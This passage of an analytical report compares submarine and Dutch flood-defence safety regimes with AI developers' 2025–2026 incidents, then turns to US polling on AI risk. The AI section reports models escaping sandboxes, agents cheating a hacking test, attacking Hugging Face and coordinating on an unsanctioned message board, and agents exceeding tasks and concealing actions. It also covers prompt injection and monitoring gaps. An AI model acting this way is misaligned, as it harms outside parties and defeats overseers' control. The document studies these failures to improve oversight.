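SUBSAFE is strict about missing evidence, but checking that records are complete does not reveal false ones. If a test card falsely shows that a casting meets the standard, every auditor who compares the card with the standard will pass the casting, just as every crew at Minot trusted the same paperwork. NAVSEA's auditors also inspect some equipment and watch some work in progress, but they can miss a casting that lacks toughness because it can look the same as a sound one.

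Catching this kind of fraud requires testing the metal again. If half of the batches had false results, and the Navy had cut its own samples from batches chosen at random, the chance of picking no batch with a false result would have been about 3% with five batches and 0.1% with ten. Some steel that narrowly failed the first time might pass a second test, so the Navy might have needed a few more. Even so, a modest number of independent tests spread over 32 years would very probably have exposed the problem. Rarer fraud would be much harder to find this way. If only one batch in 100 had a false result, 50 random retests would still have about a 60% chance of including none of the false ones.

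### How much credit the programme deserves

The Navy usually cites submarine losses before and after 1963 as evidence for SUBSAFE. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years, and since then it has lost only Scorpion. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 21 between 1963 and 2026.

But submarines were already becoming safer before SUBSAFE. Thirteen of the 16 losses came before 1945 and only three in the next 18 years. Those three were Cochino, which sank after a fire in 1949, Stickleback, which sank after a collision in 1958, and Thresher. If Scorpion is left out of SUBSAFE's record because the programme could not have prevented her loss, then Cochino and probably Stickleback should be left out of the earlier record for the same reason. That leaves Thresher as the only loss since 1945 of the kind SUBSAFE exists to prevent.

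One loss is too few to show much. If the programme had made no difference, and a loss of this kind was equally likely in any year since 1945, the chance that a single one would fall in the 18 years before SUBSAFE and not in the 63 years after it is

18 / 81 ≈ 22%.

Even this makes the contrast look slightly more surprising than it is. The Navy created the programme because Thresher sank, so her loss necessarily falls in the earlier period.

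Submarines may also have had fewer chances to fail. Thresher sank on a test dive, and according to NASA's study, construction had fallen from five submarines a year to one every two years, so there were fewer new hulls to test. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that safety comparisons should use the accident rate for a particular activity over a common period. For submarines, that would be losses per deep dive, but there seems to be no public count of deep dives.

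Better ships also account for some of the safety record. After Thresher, the Navy began welding small pipes that it had once brazed, and X-rayed the joints. It also fitted a system that could blow the ballast tanks seven times faster. These improvements protect a crew even when inspectors get careless, much as safety devices in warheads did at Minot. However, the distinction between the ships and the programme is partly artificial, because the improvements came out of the same investigations that produced SUBSAFE, and SUBSAFE inspections help keep later repairs up to the new standard.

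The steel fraud gives a rough indication of how much the safety record depended on the checks. For decades, one check did not work for about half of a major supplier's castings, yet none of the 30 affected submarines sank. Either the hulls had enough spare strength to make up for the weaker steel, or no submarine hit anything hard enough to reveal the weakness. In both cases, the clean record in those years was partly due to something other than the tests.

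Most of the favourable accounts also rely on the Navy. Sullivan was defending his own programme. Navy staff reviewed NASA's study before publication and suggested some of the wording, and the Columbia board repeated several of the study's findings almost word for word. Leveson thanks naval officers for much of her information. The Navy's admission of complacency in the 1980s is more convincing, since it had little to gain by making it. The best evidence for SUBSAFE is that the Navy was still auditing itself after two decades and acted on what it found.

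### Why the Navy could afford it

The Navy buys its submarines, operates them and decides whether they are fit to dive. A shipyard that fails an audit cannot sell the hull to a customer with lower standards. The fleet is also small enough for the Navy to keep detailed records on every ship, although Leveson counts 40,000 people in the programme, many of them employees of private contractors. Leveson argues that most of the programme's methods would work in commercial industry.

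The physical standard is unusually clear. Water pressure on the hull is

p = ρgh,

where ρ is the density of seawater, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth. At 300 metres it comes to about 30 times the pressure of the atmosphere, on every dive and in every decade. Engineers can therefore set a requirement once and test against it for the life of the ship. Dulac and colleagues argue that lowering risk is relatively easy when people understand a technology almost completely, and much harder when they don't. They give the shuttle, with its thousands of waivers, as an example of the hard case.

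Staffing has been less secure than the rules. NAVSEA hired more than 1,000 engineers from 1998 onwards, but so many others left that the net gain was only 300. Sullivan told Congress he worried that further cuts would leave too few people to support and oversee submarine work. The certificate requirement keeps the review from being cancelled, but tired or inexperienced staff could still carry it out.

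The Navy also had no competitor that could win customers by building submarines faster with fewer checks. But military rivalry with the Soviet Union led it to send Scorpion back to sea without the inspections.

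## Dutch flood defence since 1953

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and more than half could flood from the sea, the large lakes or the rivers. On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge broke through the dikes in the south-west and killed 1,836 people in the country by the usual count, or 1,835 according to the Delta Committee (1962). The government had appointed the committee within three weeks of the flood to plan better defences. The Dutch have paid for flood protection ever since, and no later flood there has killed nearly as many people.

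### Warnings before the flood

*Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) reports that until a few decades earlier, engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood on record at that spot. An EBSCO encyclopedia entry says that many residents saw no immediate threat because the dikes stood half a metre above the highest known water.

In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted how often high tides had reached each height at the Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam. The points fell almost on a straight line on logarithmic paper, with no sign of an upper limit, so a flood would eventually exceed every one on record. The government set up a Storm Flood Committee the same year. One member, Johan van Veen, had been reporting weak dikes to his superiors at Rijkswaterstaat, the national agency for water and roads. According to the Watersnoodmuseum's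 *The history of the Delta Works*, they ignored him, and he published his warnings under the name "Dr. Cassandra".

Before 1953, the highest flood on record at Hook of Holland was 3.28 metres above the Dutch reference level, in 1894. The Storm Flood Committee had advised planning for about 4 metres. The 1953 flood reached 3.85 metres.

Germany invaded in 1940, and after the war the government put reconstruction first. The Delta Committee wrote that nobody had considered the necessary measures earlier because they cost so much. Engineers did dam one river branch in 1950, and in November 1952 the minister ordered a study of closing the largest sea inlets. Van Veen submitted his latest report on 29 January 1953, two days before the flood.

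War damage was a competing need, so complacency is only part of the explanation. But the national flood record had become misleading. The Delta Committee listed eight serious floods between 1877 and 1916, then none for 37 years. It credited the improvement mainly to the dam that closed off the Zuiderzee, a large inlet further north, but that dam did not protect the south-west.

### How high should a dike be?

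The Delta Committee advised closing most of the south-western inlets, which would shorten the coast. It also advised raising the dikes along the two inlets that ships needed to reach Rotterdam and Antwerp. The resulting dams and barriers are known as the Delta Works. The last, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, opened in 1997.

The committee also wanted national standards based on the floods to expect, and not only on the worst so far. The mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how to choose a height. He added the cost of building to the expected cost of floods and looked for the height at which the total was smallest. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* gives a simplified version. The yearly chance that the water rises above a dike of height h is

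P = e^(−(h − A)/B),

where A and B come from tide records. Let D be the damage if the dike fails, and r the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth. An expected loss of P × D every year is then worth PD/r today. If I₀ is the fixed cost of starting work, k the cost of each extra metre and h₀ the present height, the total cost is

I₀ + k(h − h₀) + PD/r.

Near any given height, another metre of dike costs k and lowers the expected losses at a rate of PD/(Br). It pays to keep building until the two are equal, which happens when

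P = kBr / D.

For the province of South Holland, the committee used k = 40.1 million guilders, B = 0.33 metres, r = 0.015 and D = 24.2 billion guilders. These give

P = (40.1 million × 0.33 × 0.015) / 24.2 billion ≈ 0.0000082,

or about 1 in 122,000 a year. With A = 1.96 metres, the best height is

h = 1.96 − 0.33 × ln(0.0000082) ≈ 5.83 metres.

This calculation does not use the time since the last flood. On the same curve, a flood as high as that of 1953 has about a 1 in 300 chance of occurring each year, so most people would never see one.

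The result still depends on judgement, above all about human lives. Van Dantzig thought that the authorities, not scientists, should choose a factor by which to multiply D to allow for deaths and disruption. On these figures, every extra 23 centimetres of height halves the chance of a flood, so doubling D adds only 23 centimetres to the dike.

Politicians chose a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, about 5 metres on the same curve. By van Dantzig's method, that saved about 33 million guilders in construction but added about 148 million in expected losses. However, engineers expected dikes built for that level to have some reserve strength. For river dikes, the standard was 1 in 1,250. Much later, a national study found that weaknesses in the soil could make dikes give way before the water reached the top. It estimated that many stretches along the rivers had around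 a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year.

### Settling decisions in advance

Partly because of that study, the law has since 2017 limited the chance of flooding itself, instead of naming a water level that the dike must withstand. The infrastructure minister explained the rules to parliament in a letter, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026). Nobody behind the main defences should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. If f is the share of residents who reach safety in time and m is the share of the others who die, the highest acceptable chance of a flood is

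P = (1/100,000) / [(1 − f) × m].

For example, if half the residents evacuate and 2% of the rest die, P is 1 in 1,000. The standard is stricter where a flood could kill many people, cause very large economic damage or disable vital infrastructure.

Ministers therefore do not have to decide again how much safety is enough when there has been no recent flood. Dike managers must assess their defences periodically, whether or not there has been a scare, and strengthen any that fall short. The law requires all the main defences to meet the standards by 2050, and the government reviews the standards every 12 years.

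In 2008 a second Delta Committee, which the government had appointed in response to climate change rather than a Dutch flood, proposed a Delta Commissioner and a Delta Fund. The commissioner drafts a yearly programme. By law, the minister sends it to parliament on budget day and the cabinet responds to the commissioner's advice. The commissioner reviews the whole strategy every six years. Flood protection is therefore on parliament's agenda every year, whether or not there has been a flood.

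The fund reserves money many years ahead, so that a reinforcement project does not depend on the political mood in the year it starts. This is better protection than American health departments have, but it is incomplete, because most of the money comes from the ministry's ordinary budget and parliament still passes the fund's budget by law each year.

The other half of the money for strengthening dikes comes from the country's 21 water boards, regional authorities with their own elections and taxes. They do little except manage water, so they don't have to weigh dikes against schools as a city council does. Omroep Archipel's *Waterschap verhoogt belasting en stelt een deel van het werk uit* reports that one board south of Rotterdam is raising its tax by an average of 10% for 2027. A family in a house worth €370,000 will pay €638, up from €600. The board is also postponing some work, but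 has given priority to safety.

### The evacuations of 1995

In late January 1995 the Rhine and the Meuse rose so high that the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people, but the dikes held. Work on the river dikes had been slow since the 1970s, partly because residents objected to losing old houses and scenery. Within months parliament passed an emergency law that shortened the procedures and released money. In 1996 another law made the safety standards and regular assessments compulsory.

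A near miss therefore achieved what four decades of official policy had not. The 73 years since 1953 do not test the present system as a whole, because the legal duties are only 30 years old and the commissioner and the fund are about half that age. For much of the period, the country relied on the Delta Works, which held back the sea whether or not voters were thinking about them.

The system is largely meant to let residents forget about floods while someone else looks after the dikes. But the standards assume that many people will leave in time. If only 30% got out instead of 50%, the chance of dying would be 40% higher. The ministry has added a "layer" to its flood policy to make residents and businesses more aware of the risk. This suggests that officials think awareness is too low, though a survey would be stronger evidence.

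### Behind schedule and short of money

The government has changed its estimate of the remaining work several times. The figures below come from NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023) and Welingelichte Kringen's *1400 kilometer dijk moet versterkt, veel minder dan gedacht*.

| Date of estimate | Dikes to strengthen by 2050 | Expected cost | Money available |
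|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,500 km | – | – |
| November 2023 | 2,000 km | €15.7–32.9 billion | €12.6 billion |
| January 2025 | 1,400 km | €14–23 billion | €12 billion |

The estimate fell in 2025 largely because not every part of a substandard dike needs work. By January 2026, after ten years, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres met the standard. Finishing the rest by 2050 would take about 49 kilometres a year, more than twice the average so far. The minister told parliament that costs were rising faster than inflation and that projects had missed milestones. The commissioner's Deltaprogramma for 2026 forecasts that the share of people with the basic level of protection will rise only from 80% in 2020 to 83% in 2030.

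The funding gap for the programme, which also covers fresh water and other projects, has widened. The Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* put the shortfall to 2050 at €3.4 billion. The Delta Programme for 2026 put it at €9 billion, and the province of South Holland has since spoken of €12 billion. On 7 September 2026, the commissioner, Co Verdaas, said that the country should at least double its water spending, from about 1% of GDP to 2% (DutchNews, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026). His job is to press for such work, so parliament should check his estimates as it would any advocate's.

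Most of the delay seems to have causes other than complacency. Officials blame slow permits, scarce workers and rising prices, and a national assessment that ended in 2023 showed that the job was bigger than they had thought. The storm surge barriers are more worrying. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* reports that two of the six failed to meet legal requirements in 2025, and that Rijkswaterstaat rated their overall condition as mediocre for the first time. Maintenance had fallen behind, and the software that closes the Maeslant barrier needed replacing. These findings came from routine public checks against a legal limit, unlike the warnings before 1953.

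Officials can also make a dike meet its standard by lowering the standard. In January 2026 the minister proposed doing this for 11 stretches of dike, including one on the island of Terschelling, where the standard would go from 1 in 3,000 a year to 1 in 100. He said that more islanders could reach safety than the ministry had assumed in 2017, and that newer simulations predicted fewer deaths in some places. This differs from what NASA did with the shuttle's seals, because the limit on individual risk stayed the same and nobody used the years without a flood as evidence. Still, all 11 changes lower the standard, and the minister also mentioned rising costs. Outside experts could usefully check whether the ministry looks equally hard for places where the standard is too lax.

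### More to lose behind better dikes

Good dikes can increase the damage a flood does if they fail. Once low-lying land seems safe, people build homes and factories on it, and seldom build them to withstand a flood. This is called the safety paradox, or the levee effect.

Despite the paradox, better dikes can still reduce average losses. The expected yearly loss is the yearly chance of a flood multiplied by the damage it would cause. If better dikes cut that chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would rise only if the potential damage grew more than a hundredfold, which would take over 200 years at 2% a year. But the losses would then come in rarer, larger disasters, which are harder to recover from. Van Dantzig warned that beyond some point a flood could leave the country without the means to reclaim the land.

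A fixed probability therefore becomes less adequate as a country grows richer. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" for this reason. A follow-up, *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), argues that the chance of a flood has to fall over time to keep the expected loss within bounds. If potential damage grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and the dike needs another 23 centimetres to compensate. Van Dantzig estimated that dikes sink relative to the sea by about 70 centimetres a century, or about 25 centimetres in 35 years. On these figures, the growth in potential damage accounts for almost half of the extra height needed.

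It is hard to say how much of that growth the dikes caused. Rotterdam would have attracted people anyway because of its port, and the government builds the strongest dikes where there is already most to lose. But good protection removes the experience of flooding that might make builders cautious. Someone who lives for 80 years behind a dike with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year has a more than 99% chance of never seeing it fail.

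### An unusually measurable hazard

Few other dangers suit these methods as well as flooding does. The Dutch can see the water, and they have reliable records of its height at the Hook of Holland since 1888. They know that higher dikes reduce the risk, and roughly what another metre costs. The people who pay a water board's tax live behind its dikes, so they cannot easily leave the cost to others. By contrast, nobody knows the yearly chance of a pandemic very well, or how far a given amount of spending would lower it.

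Dikes also decay slowly. Van Dantzig estimated that a dike nobody raised for ten years would sink about 7 centimetres, which would make the water about 24% more likely to rise above it. A surveyor could measure the loss, and a later parliament could have the dike raised again. A health department that loses experienced staff for ten years is much harder to restore.

The Dutch standards go far beyond anything observed. Van Dantzig had less than 70 years of reliable tide records to estimate floods that might come once in 10,000 years or more. The highest floods in those records tended to occur more often than his straight-line fit predicted, and he suspected that a different kind of storm had caused them.

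## AI developers and their own incidents, 2025–2026

Dutch dike managers work to limits set by law, and a minister who wants to relax one has to tell parliament. AI developers write most of their own safety rules and can change them much more easily. In 2026, several had to decide what to do when their models broke out of test environments.

The history of the shuttle's seals suggests that a developer is normalizing deviance, in Diane Vaughan's sense, when four things are true: it had a stated standard, something breached that standard, people found a reason to carry on, and the breach then became the new baseline, so that the next one looked ordinary. If only the first two are true, the developer has had an incident.

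### Malicious instructions and "it worked last time"

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger accused AI companies of this kind of complacency. He was writing about agents, products that let a language model take actions such as sending email or running code. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, and the agent may obey them. Companies know about this attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, but they sell agents anyway.

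Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's argument that companies treat unreliable output as reliable. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax or skip human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". Willison, a programmer who had worried about the same problem, asked whether anyone would care before an attack caused real economic harm and made headlines.

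A clean record is weak evidence of safety here, as it was for the shuttle. The vulnerability does harm only when someone exploits it, and attackers choose when to attack. Attacks become more profitable as people give agents access to bank accounts and company files, so the early record is a poor guide to later years.

Rehberger's charge only partly passes the four-question test. Letting untrusted text trigger important actions is bad security practice, but a company that never promised human review has not departed from its own standard by skipping it. Complacency describes that behaviour better. To show a drift, researchers would need to measure how often people let agents act without review, and whether that rate rises as people get used to the agents. Some of any increase would still be sensible if the tasks were harmless.

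### Agents that exceed their instructions

AI agents also overstep when no attacker is involved. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. In 25, the agent went beyond its task and concealed something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of these cases if developers applied it.

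The list cannot show how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, picking the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Companies shared two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for so many cases only because it published more detail, and a developer that published nothing would appear to have had no incidents. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

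### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, described incidents involving a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff had told the model to post the results of one experiment only on the company's internal chat, but it escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published them on a public website. On another task, it tried to get other systems' private answers.

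OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behaviour before staff began using the model. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. It then reran a small set of tasks where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the violations, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

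When its standard was breached, OpenAI stopped instead of finding a reason to carry on. The return to use deserves more suspicion. OpenAI designed the safeguards after learning about these failures, so rerunning the same tasks was a weak test of how the safeguards would handle new ones. In one of the "low-severity" misses, an agent tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. If OpenAI gets used to such attempts, it could come to treat "low severity" as NASA treated its range of acceptable erosion. The company had also tuned the safeguards to interrupt less often. It said this did not weaken them, which is plausible because the first version was deliberately strict, but outsiders cannot check without knowing what the monitor now lets through.

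### Two warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

By the time that account appeared, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The models searched for the test's answers and found them in Hugging Face's production database.

The dates below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's posts, and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The number of attacking agents comes from the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

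| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices that models under test are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which OpenAI traces to agents using an improvised message board to move around its network; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 7–13 July | About 1,200 agents use an unsanctioned message board to work on cheating the test; about 700 attack Hugging Face, and agents run code on 41 of its servers |
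| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the research prototype involved |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training and tightened its rules |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

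In its first account, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left the new safeguards for long-running models off during the evaluation to measure what the models could do without them. This is a reasonable way to test a model, but it made it more important to isolate the test environment. OpenAI had applied the lesson of the earlier failures to everyday use of its models, but not to the tests in which the models were most dangerous.

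The June decision comes closest to normalization. OpenAI had a standard, since it described the test environment as highly isolated, and its staff knew in May that models had breached that isolation. In June, other staff received a second warning and judged that work could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

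The fourth element is harder to find, because there is no sign that anyone wrote a new limit allowing escapes or cited the harmless escape in May as a reason to ignore the alert in June. The case looks more like November 1981, when nobody raised the first eroded O-ring at the next flight review, than like the formal waivers of 1985. Around the same time, OpenAI had suspended another use of its models because of similar behaviour. This suggests uneven rules within the company more than a general acceptance of escapes.

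NASA had more than four years between the first eroded O-ring and the loss of Challenger, while OpenAI had about six weeks between the first known escape and the break-in. An annual safety review might have caught NASA's slipping standards in time, but it would have come too late at OpenAI.

### What the developers changed

Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Google and Meta have also reported cases since July in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden.

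OpenAI made the most detailed changes. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. One of the leading developers had therefore not met the condition in METR's claim that monitoring works "if applied".

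OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Had that rule applied in June, and had the alert counted as critical, staff would have needed proof that nothing was wrong before letting the evaluation continue. The Navy's submarine programme also places the burden of proof on those who want to proceed.

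Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Managers will be tempted to reduce that large amount because monitoring finds little when things are going well. A lower figure would be worth asking about, though it could reflect more efficient monitors rather than complacency.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, after finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability. The changes OpenAI has announced so far add requirements, whereas NASA loosened its limits to accommodate the damage.

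OpenAI also allowed a limited outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the May and June warnings. The decision most relevant to normalization is therefore known mainly from OpenAI's own report. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings.

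### The September escape

In September another OpenAI research model got limited access to the internet through a configuration error. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays a TechCrunch report that an agent reached public chatbot services and that users' images leaked as a result (*Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*, 2026).

This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and errors in OpenAI's own set-up. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked. It later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网.

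The rules announced in August did not prevent another escape. But while one evaluation in June continued despite an alert about escaped agents, a contained escape in September halted training on OpenAI's best models. This is the best evidence that the company had not come to accept such breaches, though any organization could be expected to react this way two months after a scandal.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

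Anthropic weakened a written commitment before any of these incidents became public. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer reports that the company now commits to putting safeguards in place, publishing safety evaluations and explaining how it is handling risks. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

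Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. PC Gamer was less charitable, saying in its headline that the company had ditched its "defining safety promise" because its rivals were not slowing down. A promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing difficult, so on that reading the new policy gives up the promise when it is most needed.

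Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason for lowering its standard, which is closer to the production pressure that Vaughan described at NASA. This wasn't normalization of deviance, because Anthropic did not justify the change by citing a run of harmless breaches.

Anthropic's argument depends on how rivals react, because a lone pause slows everyone if they follow but mostly hands them the lead if they don't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that recruits and customers reward responsible companies, so competitors generally copy good practices in a "Race to the Top". By that logic, a pledge to pause might also have spread. The two positions are compatible only if companies copy easy precautions but not burdensome ones, and in that case voluntary rules will be weakest where they matter most.

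The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. OpenAI maintained that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

### From October to December

The two companies were still spending money and time on caution at the end of the year. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. It also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The company said the six-week training delay was not a reaction to any incident, and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It had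 already moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others.

Anthropic delayed the release of its next AI model 11 days after going public. This could have frightened new shareholders, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose. She also notes that Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, so it may also have delayed the release to protect its reputation. One critic, thezvi, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best practices Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate", and that the company only sometimes accepts the downsides of doing the right thing.

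On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). But according to 凤凰网, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of what models gain by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code, so nobody outside can verify them, which would make it easy for the company to move a threshold based on them.

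The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood, done earlier in the year and published in October, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then, the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

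It is too early to say whether the new caution will last. American flood insurance take-up was still rising a year after a flood, and the decline at Minot and Malmstrom took longer than five months to show. New disclosures about the July incidents are also still coming out, and they serve as reminders.

### Standards and practice

OpenAI changed both its written standard and its practice in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It now has explicit rules on isolation, monitoring and when staff should stop a run, and an outsider could in principle ask whether it kept them. The long-running model's earlier failures had led OpenAI to improve safeguards for everyday use, but it did not extend them to hacking tests until agents had attacked another company. After the September escape, OpenAI mainly changed its practice, by stopping training and then cutting off internet access. According to Rehberger,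 prompt injection had changed neither standards nor practice because it had not yet caused a large enough loss.

Anthropic weakened its promise in February without any known breach, but by November it was behaving more cautiously than the remaining promise required. Amodei hopes to formalize the November measures over time, but until they are in the policy, Anthropic could drop any of them without breaking a rule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a written framework on the pace of development is due in January. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also publicly archives goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, with dates and the original wording, which makes it harder to revise those goals unnoticed.

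## Public and political attention to AI risk, 2022–2026

The precautions that AI developers adopted in 2026 took time and money, and developers will probably find it harder to drop them if voters and politicians are watching. Attention might last longer for AI than for floods or pandemics, because people use the technology every day and developers keep releasing more capable models. But the same steady exposure could make the danger seem ordinary. American pollsters have asked some of the same questions about AI since 2021, and their results are the longest record of whether attention has lasted or people have grown used to the danger.

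### Concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. It has changed little since, although AI systems have become far more capable.

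| Year | All adults (% more concerned than excited) | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Ageing would account for about two points of the fall, because over three years people from the less worried group below replace about a fifth of a 15-year age group (roughly 0.2 × (59 − 48)). The rest of the fall suggests that many people in their fifties and early sixties became less worried.

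Using AI may make people less afraid of it, but the evidence is mixed. Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026) describes Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, taken in April. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 46% feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. The gap may instead arise because people who dislike AI avoid it. Concern has also grown fastest among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots.

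Pew found a plateau, but Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. People seem to have been getting more comfortable with AI until something changed their minds. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents cannot have been the cause, because Gallup interviewed people in May and Pew in June.

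Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) better indicates how the break-in affected opinion. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, so this measure did not rise over a summer of alarming news. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) instead reported rising concern. In its September survey, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

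Other autumn polls also found widespread worry. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in late September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But a high figure in one poll does not show that worry has risen without earlier answers to the same question for comparison.

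### Fear of extinction and priority when voting

Pew's question about whether people are more concerned than excited about AI does not measure fear of catastrophe. In 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to take jobs, and someone who expects this can be more concerned than excited without having thought about extinction.

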